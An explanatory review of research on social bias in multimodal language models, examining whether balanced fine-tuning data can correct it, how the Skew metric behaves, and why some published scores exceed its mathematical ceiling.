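# Why balanced fine-tuning data fails to remove social bias from multimodal large language models

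## Background: biased image models and the idea of balanced data

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that accepts both images and text and answers in text. A user can give it a photograph of someone and ask what that person does for a living. Its answers about people often follow social stereotypes: it may label women as nurses more readily than men, or old people as belligerent more readily than young people. An obvious fix is to train the model further on a balanced dataset, in which every group appears equally often with every label. *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, August 2024) argues that this is not enough, because ordinary training gives every image the same weight even though the model already favours some pairings of group and label.

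### How the models are built and trained

Most MLLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into a list of numerical vectors. A connector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted vectors and the user's question and produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

LLaVA-1.5, one of the models Cheng and colleagues used in their experiments, is a simple example. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced it, uses a two-layer neural network as the connector and takes its encoder from CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. According to *Imp* (2024), the encoder outputs 576 vectors, one for each cell of a 24 by 24 grid laid over the image, and the connector resizes each to match a word vector. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL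 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three modules, with a newer encoder and a connector that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token.

Developers usually start with an encoder and a language model that have already gone through pretraining, the long first stage of learning from very large collections of text or captioned images, and join them with a connector. LLaVA-1.5's developers first trained only the connector. They then trained the connector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of an image, an instruction and a good answer, a stage called instruction tuning. Qwen-VL, another of the models Cheng and colleagues tested, went through three stages. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), its developers first trained the encoder and connector on image-text pairs, then trained all the parts together on tasks such as captioning and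 reading text in images, and finally tuned the model to follow instructions. Newer models follow the same pattern on a larger scale. Qwen3-VL's developers trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then the whole model on roughly two trillion more before introducing instruction data.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. The objective is usually the same as in the earlier training stages, which is to make each token of the reference answer more probable, given the image, the instruction and the preceding tokens. Because this objective has no term for fairness, people who use standard fine-tuning to reduce bias can do so only through their choice of images and answers.

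### Where the bias comes from

Much of the bias in image models comes from the web. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labels the perceived gender and race of about 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. Men made up 42% of these people and women 35%; the rest had no clear gender label or shared a bounding box with someone else. Among images whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, the share of men was 57% above its baseline and the share of Black people 51% above. The share of Middle Eastern people was 206% above, or about three times its baseline.

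The same group then checked whether these patterns reappear in models. For some two thousand social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they compared how often the matching images showed women with how strongly a trained model associated the category with women. A linear fit explained 60 to 70% of the variation in gender bias, both in CLIP models and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. There was too little data to draw a conclusion about race. The result doesn't directly cover LLaVA, whose encoder is OpenAI's original CLIP and was trained on a collection that OpenAI never released, but it would be surprising if that collection were very different. The usual data cleaning doesn't seem to help either. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate and Slaughter, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models and found that those trained on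 datasets filtered for better performance tended to be more biased.

The language model also brings associations learned from text. *VIGNETTE* (2025) compared Llama-3.2's choices about people with and without an image. With images, the model more often picked British, Scottish and other European identities; with text alone, it more often picked Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani ones. Adding images therefore changed which groups did badly, which makes it hard to blame a single component. An MLLM's inherited bias is the bias it already has when fine-tuning starts, whichever component it came from.

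*Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, the conference version of the argument, which Cheng, Guo and colleagues published at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, opens with an example. They gave the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA a photograph of two nurses and asked how many nurses there were. The model reported one, a female nurse, with a stated confidence of 96%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the miscount to the model associating nurses with women much more than with men. One photograph can't establish that, since these models also miscount things that have no gender, but it does show what the bias looks like to a user, who gets a wrong number and no sign of why.

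The problem persists in models newer than LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, which date from 2023. Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, tested 23 open models, including the recent Qwen3.6, on scenes with two people and a question that the scene doesn't answer. For instance, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The right answer is always "unknown". Every model chose it less often when the people appeared in a picture than when a text described them, by 29 percentage points on average. The least affected model, the largest Qwen2.5-VL, chose it 95% of the time with text and 85% with pictures.

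When the models wrongly picked one of the two people in a picture, their choice matched the human stereotype about 73% of the time. Unbiased guessing would match it about half the time, so the errors reflect bias and not just a readiness to guess. The models' ability to recognize the relevant characteristic doesn't explain the result, since in a separate check, seven of them could tell which person had it in more than 90% of cases.

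Commercial models are harder to test because they often refuse to judge people from photographs. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that GPT-5 declined between 49 and 97% of the prompts they sampled from four earlier benchmarks. They avoided refusals by attaching a face as the user's own photo and asking for something unrelated, such as a short story about an imaginary person. All 20 models they tested, including GPT-5, wrote different characters for different users, with mechanics appearing more often for men and nurses more often for women. On a scale from 0 (no difference between groups) to 100, GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and the worst open model scored 48. Any finite set of stories will score somewhat above zero by chance, so the direction of the differences is probably more informative than their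 exact size. Neither study covers the commercial models released since GPT-5.

### Attributes, concepts and counterfactual images

Cheng and colleagues use the terms "social attribute" and "social concept" for the two things that a biased model wrongly links. A social attribute is a characteristic that a group of people share. Their paper uses two genders (male, female), seven races (White, Black, Indian, Southeast Asian, East Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino) and two ages (young, old), all as perceived by an annotator or a model. A social concept is a label that society attaches to an individual. For example, a biased model might link the attribute "female" to the concept "nurse".

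A counterfactual dataset is meant to break the link between a person's gender or race and the rest of the scene by showing the same scene with different people. If a woman in a laboratory coat is matched with a man in the same scene, and both are matched with people of other races, then the coat doesn't predict the wearer's gender or race within the dataset. Real photographs almost never come in such sets, so researchers generate the images.

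The dataset that Cheng and colleagues built is called CMSC, for "Counterfactual dataset with Multiple Social Concepts". It has 18 concepts in three groups:

| Group | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Personality | compassionate, belligerent, authority, pleasant, unpleasant |
| Responsibility | tool user, weapon user, career, family, chef working, earning money |
| Education | middle school, high school, university, good student, bad student, science, arts |

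Each concept has a written prompt with blanks for race, gender and age. Filling them in with seven races, two genders and two ages gives 28 versions of every concept. The prompt for "pleasant" specifies a friendly smile, a relaxed posture and casual clothes, with a sunny park in the background. For the three school levels, the wording also changes with age, which causes a separate problem.

Cheng and colleagues fix the race and use the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to make four base pictures, one for each combination of gender and age. They then change only the race with a technique called Prompt-to-Prompt, because generating all 28 pictures independently would make them unrelated. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps, and at each step its attention maps link regions of the image to words in the prompt. Prompt-to-Prompt copies those maps from one run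 into another whose prompt differs by a word, so the pose, clothes and room stay largely the same when "White" becomes "Black". Only race is controlled this tightly, because pictures that differ in gender or age come from separate runs and can differ in other ways too.

Repeating this a hundred times gives about 50,000 candidate images for the test set. Cheng and colleagues use an automatic score to remove pictures that do not match their prompt, and three people vote out those that are badly drawn or unfit to show. If the pictures for one attribute turn out poorly, they discard the whole set, including the good ones, because keeping those would upset the balance. They also trim concepts and groups that the generator draws too easily. This left 12,019 test images, and a similar process produced 48,134 for training.

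Two older datasets are useful comparisons, and they are balanced in different senses. *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) used the same editing technique on a much larger scale, generating 5.4 million images and keeping 170,832. Its sets vary two attributes at once, so a construction worker may appear in all twelve combinations of six races and two genders. Other sets vary physical characteristics such as body type. The dataset's 260 concepts are all occupations, so it includes many female construction workers but doesn't cover personality traits such as belligerence. Cheng and colleagues saw this narrow range as a reason to build CMSC.

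Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built *FairFace* from real photographs, collecting 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo site Flickr. They had three crowd workers judge the race, gender and age of each face, and during collection they adjusted how many pictures they drew from each country so that White faces would not dominate. They aimed mainly to balance race, and they accept that balancing every combination of attributes is not feasible with photographs from the wild. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) supports this, reporting uneven numbers across both age and race after merging the nine age bands into five. FairFace also has no labels for what the people do or are like. When Cheng and colleagues use it to test models on real faces in their 2024 preprint, they take their concept labels from SocialCounterfactuals.

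### Two forms of the claim

In a paper first posted in 2024 and published at ICCV in 2025, Cheng and colleagues claim that fine-tuning on a balanced dataset, with every image counting equally, does not properly correct a model that is already biased. They compare the problem to treating acidic water, which requires adding something alkaline rather than more plain water. Their method, counter-stereotype debiasing (CSD), therefore shows the model more of the cases it neglects, such as male nurses, and gives them more weight.

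The ICCV paper makes a strong and a weak version of the claim. Where it introduces the method, it calls equal treatment of all images "ineffective in addressing the social bias problem in MLLMs", which implies that balanced fine-tuning doesn't work. In the introduction, it calls the result only "sub-optimal", which implies that balanced fine-tuning works, but less well than weighting the images against the model's bias.

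The strong and weak forms of the claim need different evidence. A single solid case of balanced fine-tuning removing a large part of a model's bias would refute the strong form. No number of such cases would refute the weak form, which has to be tested by comparing both methods on the same model and images, with settings chosen fairly for each. The weak form also leaves open how large the advantage is and whether Cheng and colleagues are right about the reason for it. The paper's own introduction already casts doubt on the strong form, because it reports that plain fine-tuning on CMSC removed 64% of the bias in the smaller LLaVA, compared with 30% for SocialCounterfactuals. Those percentages are based on Skew, which compares a group's share among the images given a label with its true share.

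## How the bias is measured, and what the measure can miss

Cheng and colleagues measure bias by having a model label every image in a test set and then counting how many images from each group receive each label. Their measure, Skew, comes from research on search rankings. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) used it at LinkedIn to check whether the top results of a recruiter's search contained each group in the desired proportion. Cheng and colleagues instead compare each group's share of the images that a model gives a certain label with its share of the images that truly have that label.

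### Skew, MaxSkew and MinSkew

For a social attribute *a* (such as female) and a social concept *c* (such as nurse), the definition is

$$\text{Skew}_{a|c} = \ln\left(\frac{\hat{\gamma}_{a|c}}{\gamma_{a|c}}\right)$$

where $\hat{\gamma}_{a|c}$ is the share of people with attribute *a* among the images the model labels *c*, and $\gamma_{a|c}$ is their share among the images whose true label is *c*. Skew is positive if the model gives the label to a group too often relative to other groups, negative if too rarely, and zero if the two shares match.

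Suppose a test set has equal numbers of men and women, including among its nurses. A model labels 400 images "nurse", and 280 of them show women. The share of women is 0.7 where it should be 0.5, so Skew is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for women and ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for men. Raising *e* to the power of the Skew gives the ratio of each group's actual share of the "nurse" labels to its fair share, which is 1.4 for women and 0.6 for men.

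With eleven attributes and 18 concepts, CMSC yields 198 Skew values per model. To summarize them, Cheng and colleagues take the highest and the lowest value for each concept and average each over the set of concepts *C*:

$$\text{MaxSkew} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\max_{a}\,\text{Skew}_{a|c} \qquad \text{MinSkew} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\min_{a}\,\text{Skew}_{a|c}$$

If the nurse example were the whole test, MaxSkew would be 0.34 and MinSkew −0.51. MaxSkew can't be negative and MinSkew can't be positive. The shares within gender, race or age add up to one, so one group's share can rise only if another's falls.

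The sign of a Skew is easy to interpret, but its size is not. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of fairness measures, attributes this difficulty to the logarithm. It matters most when bias reductions are given as percentages. The 64% reduction that Cheng and colleagues report for plain fine-tuning of the smaller LLaVA corresponds to a change in MinSkew on FairFace from −2.88 to −1.02. This means that the worst-off group for a typical label went from about 6% of its fair share to about 36%, which is a large improvement but still far from parity.

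### A ceiling but no floor

A group's share among the labelled images can't exceed 1, so its Skew can't exceed

$$\ln\left(\frac{1}{\gamma_{a|c}}\right) = -\ln \gamma_{a|c}$$

In a balanced test set, each gender has a true share of one half, so Skew can't exceed ln 2 (0.69). The same limit applies to two age groups. With seven races, the true share is one seventh and the limit is ln 7 (1.95). Skew has no lower limit and goes to minus infinity as a group's share of a label approaches zero. Geyik and colleagues note that the calculation may need an adjustment to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, but Cheng and colleagues don't describe one.

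If a model gives the label "nurse" only to women, women's Skew for that label is 0.69. A race whose share of a label doubles from 14% to 29% has the same Skew. Because MaxSkew takes the highest value over gender, race and age together, a moderate preference for one race can hide total segregation by gender.

MinSkew has a different weakness. It can depend on a handful of images. Suppose a model gives some label to 600 images, and only two of them show a person of a certain race. If only one did, the Skew for that race would be 0.69 lower, a drop as large as the highest possible Skew for gender. Averaging over 18 concepts reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. A small nonzero score also doesn't necessarily indicate bias. With about 600 images per label, a model guessing at random would typically get a MaxSkew of roughly 0.1, because MaxSkew is the largest of several noisy values.

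### Scores above the ceiling

Some of the published scores are higher than the formula allows. These are the MaxSkew values for the four models before any fine-tuning, on each of CMSC's three concept groups and on the whole dataset. (Bunny is another open model of about the same size as the smaller LLaVA.)

| Model | Personality | Responsibility | Education | All of CMSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 2.50 | 2.22 | 3.98 | 1.48 |
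| LLaVA-13B | 0.68 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 2.58 | 2.27 | 2.41 | 1.10 |
| Bunny-8B | 1.42 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 1.42 |

Six of the twelve group scores are above 1.95. Each score is an average of values that can't exceed 1.95 on a balanced test set, so these six should be impossible. Cheng and colleagues also report an individual Skew of 1.6 for the pairing of "old" with "belligerent" in the untuned LLaVA-13B, above the ceiling of 0.69 for two equally common ages.

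An unbalanced test set after filtering could explain this, since a rarer group has a higher maximum Skew, but the imbalance would have to be large. For a Skew of 1.6, old people could make up at most 20% of the "belligerent" images. For an average Skew of 3.98, the favoured group's true share would have to be around 2% or less. That is about 11 images out of 600, compared with 86 if the images were split evenly by race. In the supplement to their 2024 preprint, Cheng and colleagues describe the test set as balanced, with around 600 images for each concept and an even distribution of ages and genders.

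They may instead have computed the scores with a formula other than the printed one. They write "log" without a base, and mistakes about the base do happen. Geyik and colleagues themselves give the natural logarithm of 0.5 as about −0.3, which is the base-10 value (the natural logarithm is −0.69). Base 10 would make the ceilings even lower. Base 2 would raise them to 1 for gender and age and 2.81 for race, which is high enough for some of the scores but not for the 3.98 or the 1.6. Treating every combination of race, gender and age as its own group would give a ceiling of ln 28 = 3.33, still too low for 3.98, and would conflict with the count of 198 pairs.

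The group scores also don't match the scores for the whole dataset. Weighted by the number of concepts, LLaVA-7B's three group scores average 2.98, about twice its score of 1.48 on all of CMSC. LLaVA-13B scores lower on the whole dataset than on any of its parts, which couldn't happen if the model gave the same answers in both tests. The most likely reason is that the options differed. When Cheng and colleagues test personality, they offer the model only the personality concepts, and it would presumably choose differently if offered all 18. Different options can't explain the values above 1.95, though, because that is the maximum whatever the options are.

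The published description doesn't settle which explanation is right. The comparison between fine-tuning methods relies on the whole-dataset scores, and none in the table is above 1.95. If Cheng and colleagues computed every row the same way, the ranking of methods may well be sound. But it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from the size of the group scores.

### What a score of zero can hide

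Skew depends on who gets a label, not on whether the label is right. A model that labels everyone a nurse gives that label to men and women in their true proportions, so its Skew for "nurse" is zero. (For every other label, the formula divides zero by zero, so that case needs a separate rule.) A model that guesses without using the image would also score close to zero. So would a perfect model, because it would apply "nurse" to exactly the images of nurses.

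Fine-tuning could therefore lower Skew on CMSC for at least three reasons. The model's association between women and nursing may have weakened. The model may have become better at recognizing the concepts as Stable Diffusion draws them, for example by learning that a laboratory means "science", while the association remains for pictures without such clues. Or its answers may have become less accurate in a way that treats every group alike.

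Accuracy on the concepts would help separate these cases, but Cheng and colleagues don't report it. They do report accuracy on VQAv2, MMBench and TextVQA, three general benchmarks that test whether a model can still answer ordinary questions about images and read text in them. Those results make it unlikely that fine-tuning broke the models, but they don't show how often a model picks "chef working" for a picture of a chef. *Bias in the Picture* (2025), a benchmark of 1,343 questions about news photographs, supports reporting both accuracy and bias, since models whose answers were more faithful to the image were not necessarily less biased.

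For some CMSC images, a correct answer would count as bias. The preprint's image prompt for old people under "university" repeats the wording for "middle school", describing a person in their sixties with worn-out clothes and calloused hands, whose education ended at middle school. If Cheng and colleagues generated the images from that wording, a model that interprets them correctly should answer "middle school". Skew would then count the model as associating old people with "university" too rarely. This affects one of the 18 concepts, but that concept is in the education group, where LLaVA-7B has its strangest score.

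### A prompt that asks for judgement by race

In the ICCV paper, the test question begins "Based on the race, gender, and age of the face" and then asks which of the listed concepts the person is. It ends with an instruction to respond with one of those concepts.

The prompt instructs the model to judge people by race, gender and age, so a high Skew may partly measure how well the model follows instructions. This also complicates the comparison with fine-tuned models, because training on images with correct labels could teach a model to ignore the opening phrase and look at the scene. That would lower Skew without changing how the model answers a neutral question. A model that still treats groups equally when told to use race has passed a hard test, and the comparison used the same question for every method. But the scores are weak evidence of how much bias users would encounter in ordinary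 use.

The preprint gives a different example of a test question, "What is this person's occupation?", yet its scores for the untuned models match those in the ICCV paper to four decimal places. Two different questions would almost certainly produce different scores, so both sets of scores probably come from one set of answers, though it is less clear which question produced them.

The wording of a question affects how these models answer. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and four other models on 5,010 face photographs, most of them from FairFace. They asked about 100 personality traits in five equivalent ways, such as "Does the person look [trait]?" and "Can this person be described as [trait]?", and recorded the probability of a "yes". The probabilities differed significantly between wordings, and the researchers advise against relying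 on any single one.

None of their five wordings mentions race, gender or age, yet they still found plenty of bias. For all 50 negative traits, LLaVA-1.5 was more likely to answer "yes" about men than about women. Averaged over gender, race, age and skin tone, it treated groups significantly differently on 98 of the 100 traits. These differences are widespread but not necessarily large, because with thousands of images even tiny differences are significant, and a trait counts if any one of the five wordings reveals a difference. Still, the results rule out Cheng and colleagues' prompt as the only source of LLaVA's bias.

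The formula for Skew needs, for example, the share of women among the true nurses, but FairFace has no concept labels to show who is a nurse. The labels borrowed from SocialCounterfactuals only provide a list of occupations to choose from. The "true share" must therefore be something else, most likely each group's share of the whole dataset.

With that change, the test measures whether a model assigns "doctor" and "nurse" in proportion to the number of people in each group. This is reasonable, and in one way better than the test on CMSC, because a model can't lower its score just by recognizing the right occupation. But the result depends on the target. *They're All Doctors* (2024) uses a version of Skew that compares each group with an equal share instead of its true share. For a race that makes up 10% of the images, switching between the two targets changes every Skew by 0.36.

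### Forced choices and free answers

A face alone rarely shows what someone does for a living, so the right answer for most FairFace photographs is "can't tell", but the prompt doesn't allow that answer. The forced choice is easier to defend on CMSC, since its images are supposed to show the concept.

Recent models often refuse to make such a choice. Hirota and colleagues found that open models do this as well as commercial ones. On four earlier bias benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Gemma3-27B and InternVL3.5-38B refused between 35% and 94% of the sampled prompts. A Skew computed from the remaining answers would describe only the questions that the model answered.

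A model can refuse a direct question and still be biased. For *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 700 web photographs, ten for each combination of two genders, five races and seven occupations. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 refused multiple-choice questions about the income, education, politics and religion of the people shown. The researchers then asked for descriptions of the same photographs. Across the models, the descriptions associated "doctor" mainly with men and "nurse" mainly with women, even though the collection had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. "Doctor" was among the words that most distinguished Gemini-1.5's descriptions of men from its descriptions of women. Some of these differences may come from the photographs, which can also differ in clothing and background.

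Experiments that change only the answer format isolate its effect better, but they have tested text-only models. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters the same 360 questions about gender stereotypes. The models answered by choosing an option, by rating their agreement or in their own words. Mistral-7B was the most biased when it had to choose an option and the least biased when it answered freely. Much of the difference arose because all three models declined to pick a person more often in free text. The order of the options also affected the results, sometimes reversing the apparent direction of the bias. Cheng and colleagues don't mention varying the order of their options.

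Longer answers can also reveal bias that multiple-choice tests miss. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, took scenarios with two people from a multiple-choice benchmark and replaced the revealing descriptions with "one" and "the other". They asked ten language models to continue the story and checked which person got which role. All ten favoured the stereotype. Models that scored as more biased in multiple choice did not tend to score as more biased in stories. Within a model family, the more capable models tended to look less biased in multiple choice and more biased in stories. Ten models are too few to show that the two scores are unrelated, but a close relationship would probably have shown up.

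The nearest equivalent for models that take images is Hirota and colleagues' test with the user's photo attached. Besides stories, they had models explain technical terms and answer exam questions, and checked whether the difficulty or accuracy of the answers changed with the user's gender or race. Average bias on their 100-point scale was 27 for stories, 4.7 for explanations and 1.5 for exam questions. These levels aren't strictly comparable, because the scale measures something different in each task. The correlations between tasks are more informative, and ranged from −0.11 to 0.21. With at most 20 models, the test could miss a moderate correlation, but these results give no reason to expect that a model whose forced-choice Skew has fallen will also write fairer stories.

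## What an equally weighted loss does with balanced data

Cheng and colleagues' case against plain fine-tuning is about how training adds the images up, not about the images themselves. It has four steps:

1. The model starts out biased. For example, it already links "nurse" more strongly to women than to men.
2. A balanced dataset contains as many male nurses as female nurses.
3. The training loss is a plain average, so every image has the same weight.
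4. Nothing in training therefore indicates which groups the model neglects, and much of the bias remains.

The loss for one image is the usual one for language models,

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P\left(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x_{\text{ins}},\, x_{\text{img}};\, \theta\right)$$

where $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the correct answer, $x_{\text{ins}}$ is the question, $x_{\text{img}}$ is the image and θ stands for the model's parameters. If the answer is the single token "nurse" and the model gives it a probability of 0.73, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. Direct fine-tuning minimizes the average over all *N* images:

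$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_i$$

Cheng and colleagues use an analogy with acidic water, in which the balanced dataset is plain water and extra attention to male nurses is alkali. Collecting a dataset with more male nurses than female ones would also add alkali, but they consider this impractical because models have different biases. They prefer to keep one balanced dataset and adjust how it is used for each model.

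The comparison to adding plain water to acidic water supports only the weak form of the claim. Plain water does make acidic water less acidic by diluting it, though raising the pH of a strong acid by one unit takes about ten times the volume. The loss is also less inert than water, because it responds to the model's mistakes.

### How hard each image pulls

Images with equal weight in the average loss influence the model by different amounts. Training changes the parameters in proportion to the gradient of the loss, and the gradient is larger when the model is more wrong about an image.

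Suppose the model has to choose between "nurse" and "doctor" for a photograph of a nurse. Let *z* be its logit for the correct answer, meaning the score from which it calculates a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is −ln *p*, and the force with which it pushes *z* upwards is

$$-\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dz} = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}} = 1-p$$

The pull is simply the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer.

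Now suppose the model is biased, with a logit of 3 for female nurses and 1 for male nurses. It gives the correct answer a probability of 95% for the women and 73% for the men. The pulls are 0.047 and 0.269, so a photograph of a male nurse pulls nearly six times as hard as one of a female nurse, although both have the same weight in the average. The training signal is therefore stronger for the group on which the model makes larger errors, and no one has to label that group.

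To see how quickly this corrects the bias, let each group have its own logit, which changes at a rate equal to its pull:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}}$$

The unit of training time *t* is arbitrary. The solution satisfies $z + e^z = t + \text{constant}$, which gives these values:

| Training time | Logit, women | Logit, men | Gap | Probability of "nurse", women | Probability of "nurse", men |
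|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 95.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 3.09 | 1.45 | 1.64 | 95.7% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 3.67 | 3.03 | 0.64 | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| 100 | 4.77 | 4.60 | 0.18 | 99.2% | 99.0% |

Equal weighting corrects the bias, but slowly. The gap falls by only 18% in the first 2 units of training and by about two thirds in the first 20. Progress slows because the examples have less effect on the model as it improves. By time 20, examples of male nurses affect it about as weakly as examples of female nurses did at the start. If training stops early, much of the gap remains, and giving the examples of male nurses more weight would have removed more of it in the same time.

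One might object that the gap closes here only because the model becomes good at recognizing nurses of both genders, and not because it stops using gender. A slightly richer version of the toy answers this. Let the logit for "nurse" over "doctor" be

$$z = a \cdot \text{evidence} + b \cdot \text{gender}$$

where evidence is +1 for a nurse's uniform and −1 for a doctor's coat, and gender is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the logit for the correct answer is 3 for female nurses and male doctors, and 1 for male nurses and female doctors. If all four kinds of image are equally common, the correct-answer logits follow the same equation as before. After 20 units of training, the weight on evidence has risen from 2 to 3.35 and the weight on gender has fallen from 1 to 0.32.

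Using gender helps the model with female nurses and male doctors, but it is already confident about those images. Using gender hurts with male nurses and female doctors, and because the model is less sure about them, these images have a larger effect on training. The weight on gender therefore falls, which also changes the model's answers for pictures that give no evidence of occupation. For a plain portrait of a woman, the probability of "nurse" drops from 73% to 58%.

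Unlike this toy model, a real model has billions of parameters shared by all its answers, and it could lower its loss by learning new visual cues without weakening the link between gender and occupation as directly as the toy model does. How far the correction goes also depends on the learning rate and on which layers are trained. The toy model's time scale therefore doesn't apply to LLaVA, and only the direction of the correction and its slowing are likely to carry over.

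Skew counts the labels a model picks, not their probabilities. In the toy example, the model would pick "nurse" for every nurse from the start, so its Skew would be zero. Bias shows up in Skew only if some male nurses have a negative logit. A photograph that starts at a logit of −1 has a gradient of magnitude 0.73 and crosses zero after about 1.6 units of training time. Skew could therefore improve much faster than the gap in logits.

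The published results also contradict the idea that equal weighting leaves the model without a useful signal. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on CMSC with the ordinary loss, MaxSkew and MinSkew on the CMSC test images moved towards zero in every case. MinSkew went from −1.62 to −0.71 in LLaVA-7B, from −1.51 to −0.82 in Qwen-VL and from −1.58 to −0.82 in Bunny. In LLaVA-13B it barely moved, from −1.67 to −1.51. These results are consistent with a slow and incomplete correction, although Skew can also move towards zero for reasons other than a weaker association.

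### An idea from research on rare answers

Cheng and colleagues borrowed the idea of reweighting the loss from research on class imbalance, where some answers are much rarer than others in the training data. Three of them had worked on class imbalance before.

Guo, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *Loss re-scaling VQA*, studied models that answer questions about images by relying on the wording of the question, a tendency researchers call a language prior. In the paper's illustrative example, "2" makes up 80% of the training answers to "how many" questions and "4" only 4%, so a model may answer "2" whatever the picture shows.

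Guo and colleagues ran a trained model over its training data again and compared the losses for different mistakes. The loss was large when the model answered "4" and the truth was "2", but small when it answered "2" and the truth was "4", so the mistakes typical of a language prior received the weaker correction. A likely reason is that the model gives an answer other than its usual "2" only when that answer has a high probability, which leaves little for "2", whereas it can answer "2" while still giving "4" some probability. They then gave rare answers larger weights and frequent answers smaller ones, separately for each type of question. This improved six existing models on VQA-CP, a benchmark in which the training and test sets have different distributions of answers.

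This finding is some of the best support for Cheng and colleagues' position, since it shows that the ordinary loss doesn't always give the strongest correction where a prejudice is at work. But it comes from comparing wrong answers only with other wrong answers. Guo and colleagues explain in a footnote that they ignore correct answers because these would have zero loss and send back no gradient. With cross-entropy, the loss gets close to zero but never reaches it. This drop in gradient for correct answers is also why male nurses have more influence on training in the toy example. The training data were also lopsided, with twenty images for the answer "2" to every one for "4" in the example, whereas a balanced dataset has one male nurse for every female nurse.

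Cheng and colleagues cite *On Modality Bias Recognition and Reduction* (Guo, Nie and Cheng, 2022) as their inspiration. It addresses a similar problem, in which models rely too heavily on one type of input, such as text, because it happens to correlate with the labels. Guo, Nie and Cheng tested their remedy on coloured digits, videos of actions and questions about images. For social bias, Cheng and colleagues kept the idea of unequal weights but based them on the model's Skew instead of on how often each answer occurs.

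The standard recipe for imbalanced data weights each example by one over the frequency of its class. In a balanced dataset the frequencies are equal, so the recipe gives equal weights. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026), the ordinary loss, which weights examples equally, is already aligned with the goal of training when every example represents an equal share of the population.

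Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived weights for a common way of adapting large models, in which only the last layer is retrained. They considered two classes, with a share π of the examples in the rarer one, and a ratio δ of inputs to the last layer over training examples. With a squared loss and idealized data, the weight on the rarer class that equalizes the two error rates is

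$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

provided that δ is less than 2π. The first term is the standard recipe, and the second corrects for the size of the model. If the rarer class makes up 20% of the data and δ is 0.2, the standard weight is 4 and the corrected weight is 7. For two equally common classes, the weight is 1 whatever the size of the model. Even a theory that calls for stronger weights than usual thus calls for none when the data are balanced.

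These results don't refute Cheng and colleagues, because they describe the best final model and don't account for where training started. In the social-bias problem, the imbalance is in the starting model, not the data. This difference also makes the success of weighting on rare classes weak evidence for weighting on balanced data. The case for weighting on balanced data has to rest on the speed of training, or on some limit to how far fine-tuning can move the model.

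### Whether weights matter in large networks

Researchers also disagree about whether loss weights make a lasting difference to large networks at all. The dispute began with *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018). One of its experiments is especially relevant here because it used balanced data with unequal class weights. Byrd and Lipton trained a network to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 images of each, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other.

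Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled "dog". Over 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) the effect faded, and for most weights the results became indistinguishable from those without weighting. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models with the same weights but different random starts. The first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which inflates agreement somewhat, but the weights clearly mattered little by the end.

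The effect of the weights fades because a large network can get every training image right. Weights affect which mistakes a model makes when it can't avoid them all, so they stop mattering when it can. Earlier theory had shown that when a straight boundary can separate the training data, training a linear model approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gave a formal account of the fading effect in deep networks. The toy model behaves in much the same way. Multiplying the pull of male nurses by a fixed positive number changes how fast their probability of "nurse" rises, but the probability still approaches 100% for both genders, so the gap between them disappears.

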